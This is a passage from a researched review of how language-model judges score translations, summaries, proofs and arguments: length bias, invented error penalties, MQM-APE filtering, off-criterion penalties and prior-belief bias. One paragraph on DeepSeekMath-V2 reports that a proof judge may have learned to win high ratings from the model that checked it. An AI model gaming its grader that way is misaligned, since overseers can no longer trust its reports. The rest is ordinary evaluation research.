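In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared a shorter and a longer translation of the same source, keeping only pairs that two professionals judged equal in quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer version about 58% of the time, and two small open-weight judges had almost no preference. These judges didn't penalise wordier translations of the same content, so the length penalty is most likely to distort comparisons between texts that cover different amounts of material, such as a brief answer and a thorough one.

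### Agreement with human ratings

Jiang and colleagues compared TIGERScore's scores with ratings on the seven tasks, using Kendall's τ multiplied by 100. The 13-billion-parameter TIGERScore model averaged 33.7 and GPT-4 averaged 36.4. Without ties, 33.7 would mean TIGERScore put about two thirds of pairs in the same order as the ratings.

For long answers, these ratings came from GPT-4's own comparisons rather than from people, and for mathematics they recorded only whether the answer was correct. On the other five tasks, TIGERScore averaged 36.3 and GPT-4 averaged 34.4. TIGERScore's result was impressive in 2023 for a model that could run on a single graphics processor, though both models are now long out of date.

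These figures don't measure how many penalties were false. A judge can also improve its reasons without improving its ranking. Xu and colleagues found this when they trained InstructScore further on the explanations that GPT-4 had rated most accurate. Listed errors that weren't real fell by more than half, and the average human rating of its reports rose from 0.77 to 0.88 out of 1, but its Kendall's τ hardly changed, from 0.404 to 0.403.

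In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a model that judges mathematical proofs. A judge rewarded only for giving the right score could earn full reward while citing faults that did not exist, so they added a second model to check that the faults were real and justified the score. The second model's average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed equally accurate. Because the second model also rewarded the judge, part of the gain may only show that the judge had learned to get high ratings from it. But in both studies, measuring only the accuracy of the scores would have missed the change in the reasons.

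### Error lists from newer judges

Some current models list translation errors about as well as professionals do. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) collected annotations from three expert linguists for each of 600 English–Russian translations. They tested models with a short prompt and two worked examples. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's listed errors that match an expert's, and recall is the share of an expert's errors that the judge also lists. The last column gives the share of translation pairs in which the judge's penalties favoured the same translation as the experts' penalties.

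| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 44.3% | 46.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 45.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 51.5% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 47.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.4% | 41.8% | 53.0% |

More than half of the errors that one expert marked had no match in another expert's list. An unmatched error may therefore be real, since a different expert might have marked it. But DeepSeek-V3.2's precision is too low for disagreement between experts to fully explain it. The model listed more than twice as many errors per translation as the experts did, and its rankings were close to chance.

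GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same precision and recall, but GPT-5.4 ranked pairs correctly 6 percentage points more often. A judge could therefore find errors as well as an expert and still rank translations less accurately. The ranking also depends on how severely the judge rates each error and whether its mistakes affect one translation's score more than the other's.

Almaghout and colleagues got less favourable results with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models, most of which they ran without extended reasoning. On one collection, agreement on minor errors was 0.33 among human annotators but only 0.12 to 0.17 between the models and the annotators. The models also gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the human annotators gave these a score of zero, as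 the instructions required.

Judges of mathematics have improved too, although they still penalise correct work. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid ones. TIGERScore gave a perfect score to only a quarter of the references for much easier school problems. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. GPT-5.5 often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. The omissions were real, but it penalised them too heavily.

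GPT-5.5 also rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more lenient. It accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

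## Translation scoring: what happens when unsupported penalties are removed

Professional translators have marked the errors in large collections of machine translations, so researchers can compare a judge's list of errors with a human one. The translators usually follow a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlight the faulty words, name the type of error, such as a mistranslation or a grammatical mistake, and rate its severity.

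Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, give the example of a Chinese customer's question, which a human translated as "May I ask what the status of the order is now?" A translation system produced "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" The annotators marked "Please ask" as a major error and the awkward word "situation" as a minor one. Lu and colleagues turn such marks into a score with the formula

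score = max(−25, −25c − 5m − n)

where c, m and n are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors. The translation gets −6. No score can fall below −25, so a single critical error costs a translation everything. According to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025), a typical critical error is output that isn't a translation at all.

*GEMBA-MQM* (2023) introduced a prompt that has GPT-4 mark errors in the same way. The prompt gives the model three worked examples, followed by the source and the translation, but no reference translation. The model then lists each error with its type and severity.

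### How much the marks overlap

Lu and colleagues gave this prompt to eight open-weight models and compared the results with human MQM annotations from WMT22. (WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which also runs competitions called shared tasks.) The comparison covered 106,758 segments translated from English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English.

People had also marked only a small share of the words that the models flagged. This share, which Lu and colleagues call span precision, ranged from 9.0% for Llama 3 8B to 21.2% for Tower 13B, a model trained for translation.

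These figures are shares of words, not of errors, so they don't show that the models invented the other 79% to 91% of their errors. A judge that highlights a ten-word clause because of one wrong word scores 10% even when it is right about the error. The recorded position of a flag can also be wrong. When Almaghout and colleagues asked four models for the start and end of each error, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the models had quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead.

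People also leave many errors unmarked. Popov and colleagues compared their expert linguists' annotations with the ones WMT had collected for the same English–Russian translations. The WMT annotators had marked only 12.3% of the errors that an expert marked, so an expert graded against WMT's annotations would have a precision of about 12%. That is only slightly higher than the precision of five of the eight models Lu and colleagues tested, and lower than that of the other three. The comparison is loose, because Popov and colleagues counted errors instead of words. These WMT annotators also used a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which people mark major and minor errors without naming the type, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

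Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment when they could see a model's suggestions and 0.5 when they couldn't. The annotators may have missed real errors without the suggestions, or they may have trusted the suggestions too much. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested for such trust by planting random fake errors in lists that people were revising. Almaghout and colleagues report that the revisions did uncover missed errors.

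Still, human oversights can't easily explain all the extra flags. The WMT22 annotators marked 0.67 errors per segment and almost no critical ones. Mixtral 8x7B flagged 2.83 errors per segment, and Tower 7B flagged 0.85 critical errors per segment.

### Correcting each error to see if it matters

Lu and colleagues propose MQM-APE, a method that tries to remove the flags that don't matter. (APE stands for automatic post-editing, or having a program correct a translation.) Suppose a judge reads the customer's question and lists three errors. Two are the errors that people marked. The judge also flags "now" as a major error, with the incorrect explanation that the source has no such word. With this invented error, the score is −11.

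The same model then corrects each error separately, always starting from the original translation, and compares the result with that original:

- For "Please ask", it writes "May I ask, what is the order situation now?" This is better, so the penalty of 5 stays.
- For "situation", it writes "Please ask, what is the order status now?" This is also better, and the penalty of 1 stays.
- For "now", it writes "Please ask, what is the order situation?" The customer did ask about the present, so this is no improvement, and the judge drops the penalty.

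Without the unsupported penalties, the score rises to −6, which matches the human score. The model makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two versions, and a penalty counts for half if the two answers conflict.

The method doesn't check directly whether an error exists. It drops a real error from the list if the model can't correct it, or if the correction makes too little difference. It can also keep an invented error if the model fixes something else while editing. If the model had deleted "now" and also changed "Please ask" to "May I ask", the new version might have won. Lu and colleagues suspect that Tower 13B sometimes fixed several major errors at once.

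### Results on WMT22

The table shows each judge before and after the filter. System accuracy is pairwise accuracy for whole translation systems. Segment accuracy compares different translations of the same segment and gives credit for correctly predicted ties.

| Judge | Errors per segment | Span precision | System accuracy | Segment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.49 → 0.75 | 9.0% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 83.2% | 49.5% → 51.0% |
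| Llama 3 70B | 1.02 → 0.75 | 16.2% → 17.2% | 82.5% → 85.0% | 51.8% → 53.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.83 → 1.87 | 10.5% → 10.7% | 85.8% → 85.8% | 52.5% → 53.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2.20 → 1.68 | 9.9% → 10.3% | 87.2% → 88.3% | 53.1% → 54.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.67 → 0.50 | 9.8% → 10.3% | 83.9% → 84.3% | 51.6% → 52.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.30 → 0.91 | 9.2% → 10.3% | 84.7% → 85.8% | 53.8% → 54.5% |
| Tower 7B | 2.00 → 0.83 | 17.2% → 17.5% | 81.8% → 84.3% | 48.4% → 49.6% |
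| Tower 13B | 1.75 → 0.88 | 21.2% → 21.4% | 83.6% → 85.0% | 52.1% → 52.3% |

Llama 3 8B gained 5.8 points in system accuracy, more than twice as much as any other model, and Mixtral 8x7B gained nothing. (In their text, Lu and colleagues name Mixtral 8x22B as the one that didn't improve, but their tables show it was 8x7B.) Segment accuracy rose for every model, by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

The gains in system accuracy are based on few comparisons. The published percentages fit a total of 274 pairs of systems, so Llama 3 8B ranked 16 more pairs correctly and Qwen1.5 14B one more. Mixtral 8x7B's total stayed the same because it ranked three more pairs correctly in German and three fewer in Russian. Lu and colleagues report no significance tests for system accuracy. For segment accuracy, 13 of the 24 comparisons (eight models in three language pairs) showed a significant gain.

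On 1,000 translations from English into four Indian languages, the gains in segment accuracy were mostly larger, ranging from 0.5 to 14.4 points. Qwen1.5 14B gained the most, having started with the lowest accuracy, 23%. Llama 3 8B had likewise started with the lowest system accuracy on WMT22, so the filter may mainly help judges that perform poorly.

### Did the dropped penalties cause the gap?

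Penalties for imaginary errors may have made the scores differ more from the human ones. The best evidence is a control in which Lu and colleagues deleted errors at random. This lowered segment accuracy for every model, while MQM-APE raised it, so it matters which errors the judge drops.

But the filter dropped errors that people had also marked almost as often as errors they had not. It dropped half of the errors that Llama 3 8B had marked. This raised the model's span precision only to 10.4%, whereas precision would have doubled to about 18% if people had marked none of the dropped errors. Assuming that dropped and kept errors were about equally long, the filter kept roughly 58% of the material that people had also marked and 50% of the rest. For Tower 7B, the shares were about 42% and 41%. By this measure, the filter hardly distinguished between the two kinds of errors, yet Tower 7B's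 system accuracy rose by 2.5 points.

A model's span precision is also a poor guide to how well it ranks translation systems. Mixtral 8x22B ranked them best despite a precision of only about 10%, while Tower 13B had twice the precision and ranked them less well.

Part of the benefit may come from having fewer large penalties, whether or not the errors are real. Before the floor applies, the errors that Llama 3 8B reports lower a translation's score by 8.4 points on average, compared with 1.7 for those that human annotators report. Critical errors account for 5 of the 8.4 points. When a judge wrongly calls an error critical, the score drops to the floor and the translation's other faults no longer count. Removing that error lets smaller differences affect the score again, even if the error was real and only its severity was exaggerated. The filter removed 30% of Llama 3 8B's critical errors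 and 59% of Tower 7B's.

The random control doesn't settle this, because Lu and colleagues report it only for segments, and the largest gains were in ranking systems. Over roughly 2,000 segments per system, random deletion should shrink every system's penalties by a similar proportion and leave most rankings unchanged. Ignoring all complaints about style might do more, because complaints about awkward style made up 27% of the errors the models marked but 12% of those humans marked, and were the most common kind that the filter discarded. This rule might have produced some of the same gain without any corrections, but Lu and colleagues didn't try it.

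Another difficulty is that the same model lists the errors, corrects them and approves its own corrections. Lu and colleagues compared these approvals with scores from CometKiwi, a separate program that rates translations. CometKiwi rated about 64% of the corrections that Llama 3 8B approved as improvements. Across all eight models, this share ranged from 57% to 80%, so the judges often kept a penalty because of a doubtful correction.

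When CometKiwi made the comparisons instead, segment accuracy still improved for most models, by about as much as before. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a model judging its own output. But CometKiwi was trained on human ratings of translations, so it may improve agreement by adding information about human preferences rather than by identifying invented errors.

A more direct test would have experts sort the errors a judge reports into real and invented ones, then rescore the translations with only the invented ones removed. Without that test, the experiment shows that this filter usually improves agreement with people, but not that false penalties caused the disagreement.

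### Error marking since 2025

Newer models still do poorly at marking the errors that people mark. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared three teams' main entries across 16 language pairs. The entries averaged between 9% and 13% on character-level F1, which combines precision and recall, while a second human annotator averaged 47%.

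That human average makes the gap look larger than it usually is. In some languages, annotators often marked a whole segment as wrong, which made agreement easy. Their F1 was 93% for Maasai and 78% for Egyptian Arabic, where many translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. The median across the 14 language pairs with a second annotator was 34%. For English to Chinese, the second annotator scored 12% and the best of the three entries scored 9%.

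One entry, AIP, used OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, with a prompt to mark only errors they were confident about and to keep each mark as short as possible. It still had the lowest average precision of the three entries, at 10%, and the highest recall, at 20%. Extended reasoning and an instruction to be careful weren't enough to prevent unmatched errors. Reasoning models also seem to agree with people less on minor errors than on major ones, according to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, which Almaghout and colleagues cite.

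How such entries rank depends heavily on how the results are averaged. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) re-scored the WMT25 entries that had MQM annotations. One entry came last of 13 on three measures when they pooled the errors from all translations, but first when they scored each translation separately and averaged the results. In the MQM collections they examined, between 19% and 77% of translations have no human-marked errors. A judge gets full marks on each of these if it flags nothing and zero if it flags anything. Perrella and colleagues suspect that averaging by translation rewards judges for reporting fewer errors, whether or not the omitted errors were invented.

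They also found that counting any overlap as a match favours judges that highlight long passages. The organisers of WMT26 (2026) adopted their alternative, which pools the errors and gives partial credit for partial overlap. The organisers also made a minor error count a quarter as much as a major one, and added a task in which judges only have to identify segments without errors. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the human evaluation for WMT26 contains 561,481 marked errors but records only their severity, not their type, so it can't be used to check whether the newest judges still mark style errors more often than people do.

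Popov and colleagues count any overlap as a match, so their precision figures of around 46% for GPT-5.4 aren't comparable with the 9% to 21% for the older models. Precision also depends on the human annotations. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4's precision was 49.5% on Chinese–English translations annotated with MQM and 10.7% on English–Chinese translations annotated with ESA, where a second human annotator reached only 18.1%. Popov and colleagues attribute the low figures to ESA annotators marking far fewer errors.

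Their experiments also suggest that missed errors now matter more than unsupported ones. With the GEMBA-MQM prompt, GPT-5.4 found 24.6% of the errors an expert had marked in the English–Russian translations and ranked 58.7% of translation pairs correctly. With their own prompt, those figures rose to 51.5% and 67%, while precision rose only slightly, from 43% to 46.2%. Higher precision without better recall doesn't guarantee a better ranking. DeepSeek-R1 had twice the precision of DeepSeek-V3.2 (35% against 17.4%) and slightly lower recall, but both ranked about 53% of the pairs correctly.

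Having GPT-5.4 review its own list of errors did little good. When it could add errors to the list and edit existing ones, precision stayed at about 46% and ranking accuracy fell from 67% to 65%. Unlike MQM-APE, this review didn't require the model to correct the translation and compare the results. Merging the lists of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised ranking accuracy to as much as 70%, which was still below the 74.7% that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached by itself.

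Some developers avoid error lists altogether. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, tried six kinds of prompt for their WMT26 entry and chose one that has GPT-5.4 score a translation without listing errors or justifying the score. On WMT25's English–Chinese data, this prompt separated good translations from bad ones better than CometKiwi. They also chose it for its low cost, and they don't report how well the rejected prompts did, so their choice is only weak evidence against error lists. The official WMT26 results were still pending when they wrote in November 2026.

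## Judges that mark down things they were not asked to judge

In the swimming-pool summary, writing "May" instead of "March" should lower the score for factual consistency but not for grammar. A judge that also lowered the grammar score because of the month would be giving an off-topic reason, even though the month is wrong.

### Changing one quality at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, noticed the problem when GPT-3.5 scored summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. (NLG is natural language generation.) Some of its scores matched experts' ratings of a different quality better than their ratings of the same one. Most of its scores for the four qualities also correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' ratings did. GPT-3.5 commented on other qualities when explaining its fluency scores, which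 may explain these results.

Stronger correlations don't have to mean confusion, though. Random error in ratings weakens the correlation between them, roughly according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). Suppose two qualities truly correlate at 0.6. Human ratings with a reliability of 0.5 would show a correlation of 0.3, while judge scores with a reliability of 0.9 would show 0.54. Hu and colleagues averaged 20 scores from the model for each text, which removes much of the random error, so this may explain some of the gap between the model and the experts.

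In their main experiment, they avoid the difficulty by averaging over many texts. They took 1,000 good texts and made 18 altered versions of each, mostly with GPT-4. They designed each edit to damage one quality, along with any broader quality that includes it. One original summary says that Josh wants a tablet and that Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple. One altered version contains a misspelling, "Josh wantts to buy a tablet". Another is grammatical but contradicts the source by having Brian call Apple the best brand.

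Forty people checked a sample of the edits. When they had detailed definitions of the qualities, they agreed 94.4% of the time with the researchers' plan for which scores an edit should affect.

GPT-3.5 then scored every version on 11 qualities, including overall quality. It had given most of the originals about 5 out of 5. The table shows how far some of the edits lowered its average scores.

| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradiction of the source |
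|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |

A judge that scored each quality separately would have one large number in each row. GPT-3.5 came close to this for uncommon phrases, but conflicting facts lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points. Reordering the sentences should make a text less coherent, yet it lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points, while contradicting the source lowered it by 2.91.

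Not every factual problem lowered unrelated scores this much. When the edit added details that the source didn't support, such as Brian's experience of reviewing gadgets, the score for unsupported content fell by 2.17 points but the grammar score fell by only 0.41.

GPT-4 was better at noticing damage to the quality it was asked to judge, but worse at ignoring damage to other qualities. Prometheus, an open-weight model trained as a judge, hardly distinguished between the qualities.

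Hu and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion, but the improvements were slight and unstable. They also had it list the relevant faults before scoring, or check its evaluation against the criterion, and neither worked consistently. When they removed the criterion altogether, bad grammar and contradictions still affected the scores. They concluded that the models had a default way of evaluating texts, which a written criterion only partly overrode.

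### Points off for reading between the lines

In a more recent experiment, models were supposed to write text that went beyond its source. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, split eight interviews with mathematics teachers into 712 excerpts. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to say in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express, without repeating or summarising the exact words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses using ready-made criteria from Amazon's Bedrock service, and people rated 60 of them.

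In one excerpt, an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". A model wrote that the interviewer was astonished by how much there was of something. People gave this 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". But "oh my god" makes astonishment a fair inference, and the instructions had asked for an inference.

The opposite happened when a model wrote that an interviewee who said "So we're talking about a PD that" was discussing professional development (PD), or training for teachers. The judge gave this 5 for correctness and called it an accurate summary. People gave it 2.44, because the speaker was only acknowledging a change of topic.

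Han and colleagues conclude that the judge rewarded literal correspondence with the source and penalised inference, but one of their own examples doesn't fit. Someone said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this 5 for faithfulness, and people gave it 2.22. The published remark doesn't mention extensive experience, so a literal judge should have taken points off here too. Han and colleagues shortened the excerpts for publication, and the full remark may mention it. If it doesn't, the judge was inconsistent as well as too literal.

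It is also unclear whether the judge did anything wrong in the first case. Bedrock defines faithfulness as staying grounded in the context and avoiding unsupported information. The human raters instead scored accuracy, nuance and coherence, and the published figures average all three. A judge that marks down an answer for inferring an unstated emotion may be applying its own criterion strictly, and the mistake may have been choosing that criterion for a task that calls for inference.

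These excerpts were among the largest disagreements in the sample, and Han and colleagues don't report how often each kind occurred. The judge's coherence scores didn't help find them, because 59 of the 60 interpretations got full marks.

*MÖVE*, a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, found similar strictness when three judges scored the same 200 answers for faithfulness to a source (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score 90% of the time. It called answers unfaithful unless the source spelled out the causal link, even when an answer matched the reference answer exactly. Llama 3.3 70B accepted answers that a reader could infer from the source. Scores differed more than twice as much between judges as between runs of the same judge, so rerunning one judge would not have exposed the disagreement.

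In another German test, the cause of the low score is less certain. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) asked a system questions about the fictional world of a role-playing game. One question was which kind of dragon nests in the mountains along a certain coast. The system correctly answered "Westwinddrachen" (west wind dragons) and quoted the supporting sentence from the source. A human gave the answer 4 out of 5, but the judge gave it 1, the score for answers that contradict the reference or make things up.

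Hauck and colleagues suspect that the extra sentence around the quotation made the judge see a contradiction. The system also used the wrong grammatical gender for the dragon, and either grader might have taken off a point for that. The judge returned only a number, so nobody can tell why it gave that score.

One of the researchers re-scored 50 answers by hand and gave the same score as the judge on 66% of them. Five scores differed by two points or more, and in four of those the judge had given a 1. The judge also tended to give longer answers lower scores. Hauck and colleagues call this direct evidence of a bias against length, but the longer answers may have contained more mistakes. They would need human scores for many more of the answers to tell these explanations apart.

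### Agreement mistaken for persuasiveness

An off-topic reason can come from the judge's own beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate how persuasive arguments were, from 1 to 7. Some arguments were one-sentence assertions without evidence. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" got a 1. Adding "not" after "can" raised the score to 6, and the judge's explanation cited "its reliance on evidence and scientific consensus" as a strength, although the sentence mentions neither. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

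The same thing happened across their collection of harmful claims. With the first of four prompts, every model scored the negated claim higher on average than the original, by 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. On misinformation, the gap for one model reached 3.4 points. Some prompts explicitly told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed with the claim. None of these instructions removed the gap, and they widened it in 35% to 43% of conditions.

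Zahraei and colleagues also read the judges' reasoning for bare assertions that scored 5 or more. In 1% of these cases, the judge cited specific studies that the argument never mentioned, and in 11% it appealed to a vague scientific consensus. In the other 88%, it acknowledged that the argument had no evidence and gave a high score anyway. One judge gave a 6 to a claim that it called a "generally accepted truth", while noting that the claim lacked support. The judges that favoured an author label seldom mentioned the label, but this one openly gave a reason that the prompt had told it to disregard, so its rationale may well be faithful.

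One objection is that truth can be part of persuasiveness, since a well-informed audience is harder to persuade of something false. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents that praised him. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on documents critical of him had the opposite effect.

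These are extreme examples. The average shifts were mostly between 1 and 2 points, and the model had gone through the training documents at least 40 times. The experiment shows that a belief acquired in training can change a persuasiveness score, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A judge that counts truth towards persuasiveness can only use what it believes to be true, and after that training the model presumably believed that Anvik was smart.

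Judges of essays and debates made similar mistakes. GPT-4o mini scored well-written essays with harmful conclusions 2.76 points lower than essays with the same structure and an acceptable conclusion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 0.24 points. In debates with matching speeches, GPT-4o mini favoured the side arguing for the truth by 2.05 points. Truth might reasonably count towards a persuasion score, but giving it so much weight in a score for writing quality is harder to justify.

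### How much of a verdict the criterion scores explain

Many judges score several criteria and then give an overall verdict. If the verdict rests on those criteria, the criterion scores should predict it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "schematic adherence" for how well they predict it.

They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test with 500 difficult questions in which a judge compares a model's answer with a standard one. In a single reply, the judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. Feuer and colleagues fitted the equation

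o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

where o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the five criterion scores, the βs are weights that best fit all the verdicts together, and ε is whatever the scores fail to predict. The share of variation that they explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō the average one. They also fitted a second equation with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values. (This will be the second one, because adding terms to the equation can't make it fit the same data worse.) A value of 1 means that the scores predict every verdict perfectly, and 0 means that they predict no better than always guessing the average.

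| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, repeat the range of 0.10 to 0.74 and credit it to the 2025 experiment, so it isn't an independent result. They give 0.10 as DeepSeek-R1-32B's value without mentioning that the experiment ran this reasoning model with its reasoning switched off.

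Low adherence could have causes other than a judge ignoring its own criteria. The judges were told to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of question, but the equation uses the same weights for every question. For example, a judge might go only by correctness on half the questions and only by style on the other half. Its verdicts would follow exactly from its scores, but if the two scores vary independently and by the same amount, its adherence would be only 0.5.

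This probably doesn't explain the lowest values. For most pairs of criteria, the judges' scores had an average rank correlation above 0.93. If correctness and style correlate that strongly in individual verdicts, it hardly matters which one the judge uses, and the imaginary judge's adherence rises to about 0.97. A value of 0.10 would then have to come from considerations outside the five criteria or from noise. Some of the noise may be technical, because the researchers' program recorded "no preference" when it couldn't read an answer.

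High adherence isn't necessarily good either. A judge that forms one overall impression and copies it into all five criterion scores and the verdict would get a perfect 1, even though its scores wouldn't measure the separate criteria. GPT-4o-mini may be doing this, given the correlations above 0.93. But good answers are often both correct and complete, so some correlation is expected, and Feuer and colleagues had no human scores for the five criteria to show how much.

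### A misread criterion, a general impression or an unclear criterion

A judge may score the wrong thing because it has misread the criterion. It may also form a general impression of the text that affects every score, which psychologists call a halo effect in people. Or the criterion may be ambiguous, so that people also read it differently and the judge has only adopted one of several defensible readings.

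*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) gives a clear example of a criterion that did not match its purpose. The researchers wanted to count the false claims made by AI agents working as a group. Their judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's error. The problem recurred when the researchers scored the labels of three capable judges in the same way, so a better judge would not have solved it. It also affected some of the arrangements being compared more than others, which biased the comparison.

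Rewording the criterion tests whether the judge has misread it. If it has, a clearer definition should change only the scores it got wrong. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, describing the criterion at five levels of detail produced almost the same pattern of scores, which suggests that the judge was scoring from a general impression. Newer judges may respond more to wording. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models and found that detailed prompts could make them 28.9 percentage points less lenient when they marked answers as accurate or inaccurate. The judges' own accuracy seldom changed much, however. A lower score after rewording may therefore mean only that the judge has become stricter about everything.

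For that reason, a test also needs texts that differ in a known way. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a valid judge: its verdict must stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality being judged, and must change after a small edit that alters it. GPT-3.5's coherence scores failed both, since they fell when texts contained contradictions and barely changed when sentences were out of order. Agreement with human raters is a weaker check, because Chen and colleagues found that programs that used only the surface form of texts could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of chatbot answer comparisons.

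An edit's effect on unrelated scores helps show whether a judge is scoring from a general impression. If it is, a serious fault should lower every score, but if the judge has misread one criterion, a fault should affect only that criterion's score. In Hu and colleagues' test, conflicting facts lowered the scores for every quality by at least 2.5 points. Spelling mistakes had only part of this effect, and unsupported details had almost none. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have let a few kinds of fault affect unrelated scores, rather than scoring from a general impression that any fault could worsen.

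Finding out whether the criterion itself is unclear requires several people to score the same texts, using the same definition that the judge receives. If they agree with each other and the judge differs, the judge is at fault. Most of Hu and colleagues' results pass this check. The exception is their definition of fluency, which said that repetition should count against a text. Both GPT-3.5 and the human annotators largely ignored that instruction.

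Faithfulness is less clear-cut. Dalerci and colleagues report that people who rate the faithfulness or factual correctness of summaries typically reach a Krippendorff's α of 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their three judges reached 0.51 on faithfulness. They add that a strict judge may suit public administration, where an answer shouldn't go beyond its source. In the interviews, too, individual raters agreed only modestly, with reliabilities of about 0.5. A fairer comparison there would have people score the interpretations with Bedrock's definition and the judge score them with the people's rubric, to show whether the different definitions caused the gap.

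The persuasion results have two possible explanations. The judge may take "persuasive" to include "true", or its agreement with an essay may shape its general impression and so its score. The lower scores for essays with harmful conclusions favour the second explanation. The model trained to admire Soriel Anvik could provide a sharper test if it also rated the grammar of sentences about him. Praise and criticism can be equally grammatical, so if the training raised the grammar scores for praise, a misreading of "persuasive" could not explain the increase.

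## Scores that do not follow the judge's own list of errors

Terentowicz and colleagues tested whether the errors a judge lists in a text are the reason for the score it then gives. They edited the list, held the edited version fixed and asked for the score again, much as other researchers edit a chain of thought and check the answer.

Their three judges were open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B. The texts came from three collections that people had already rated:

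- QAGS has 474 summaries of news articles, rated for factual consistency.
- SummEval has summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems. The judges scored their factual consistency, coherence and relevance.
- HANNA has 1,056 stories, written by people and programs from 96 prompts. The judges scored their coherence, relevance and complexity.

For each error, the judge quoted the faulty words, explained the problem and rated its severity from 1 to 5. It then chose one of five overall scores, from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent".

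In one HANNA story, an eight-year-old girl called Agueda walks through the forest to find a healer for her sick mother. Gemma listed four problems with the story's coherence. One, which it gave a severity of 3, was that the question "Was this an attempt to steal her energy?" comes without any build-up. Gemma scored the story "Fair".

Terentowicz and colleagues made these edits to such lists:

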